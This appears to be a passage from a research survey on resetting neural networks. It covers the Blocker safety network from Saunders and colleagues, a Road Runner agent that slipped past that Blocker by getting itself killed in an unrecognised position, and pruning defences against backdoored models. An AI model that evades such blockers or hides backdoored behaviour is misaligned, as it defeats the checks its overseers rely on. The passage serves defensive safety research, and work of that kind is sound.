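Keeping corrections in a separate network can protect them when the agent is reset. Saunders and colleagues trained such a network, the Blocker, to recognise forbidden actions and replace them with safe ones. It prevented every catastrophe in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, and in *Pong* it also worked on other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone. Resetting the agent would not damage the Blocker, because its inputs are the screen and the proposed action rather than the agent's internal features. An adapter or plasticity reserve inside the agent's network is more vulnerable,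 because a reset could change the features it relies on.

In *Road Runner*, an early version of the Blocker worked for 16 million frames. It then failed because the agent learned to replay an easy level by getting itself killed at the top of the screen, a position the Blocker had not been trained to recognise. The Blocker also needs many examples of danger. Training it for *Pong* took about four hours of a person's time, but Saunders and colleagues estimate that it would have taken 110 days if they had started with an agent that already avoided the danger zone. Developers should therefore collect examples of hazards before a system becomes good at avoiding them.

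For a language model that can wait for retraining, the most practical approach is probably to reset a copy, replay safety data to it, test the copy for hazards and keep the old version for rollback. An agent that has to keep acting while it learns would also need something like the Blocker or a second agent.

### Resets that remove unwanted behaviour

A reset can also erase behaviour that developers want to remove. Pruning quiet units weakened all three backdoors that Liu and colleagues studied. With a little fine-tuning on clean data, the defence also worked against attacks designed to survive pruning. In some cases, the combination cut an attack's success rate to 0% and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.4%. Resetting quiet units instead of removing them could have a similar effect and leave the network with fresh capacity.

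Relying on resets as a correction would be risky. If an unwanted habit depends on busy units, as the backdoors in *Temporal Poisoning* did, resetting quiet ones will leave it in place. A full reset would remove the habit, but retraining could bring it back if the data or reward that caused it had not changed. Composer would probably learn to issue invalid commands again if its training process still discarded the examples that contained them. A network could therefore pass a test straight after a reset only because it has not had time to relearn the fault.
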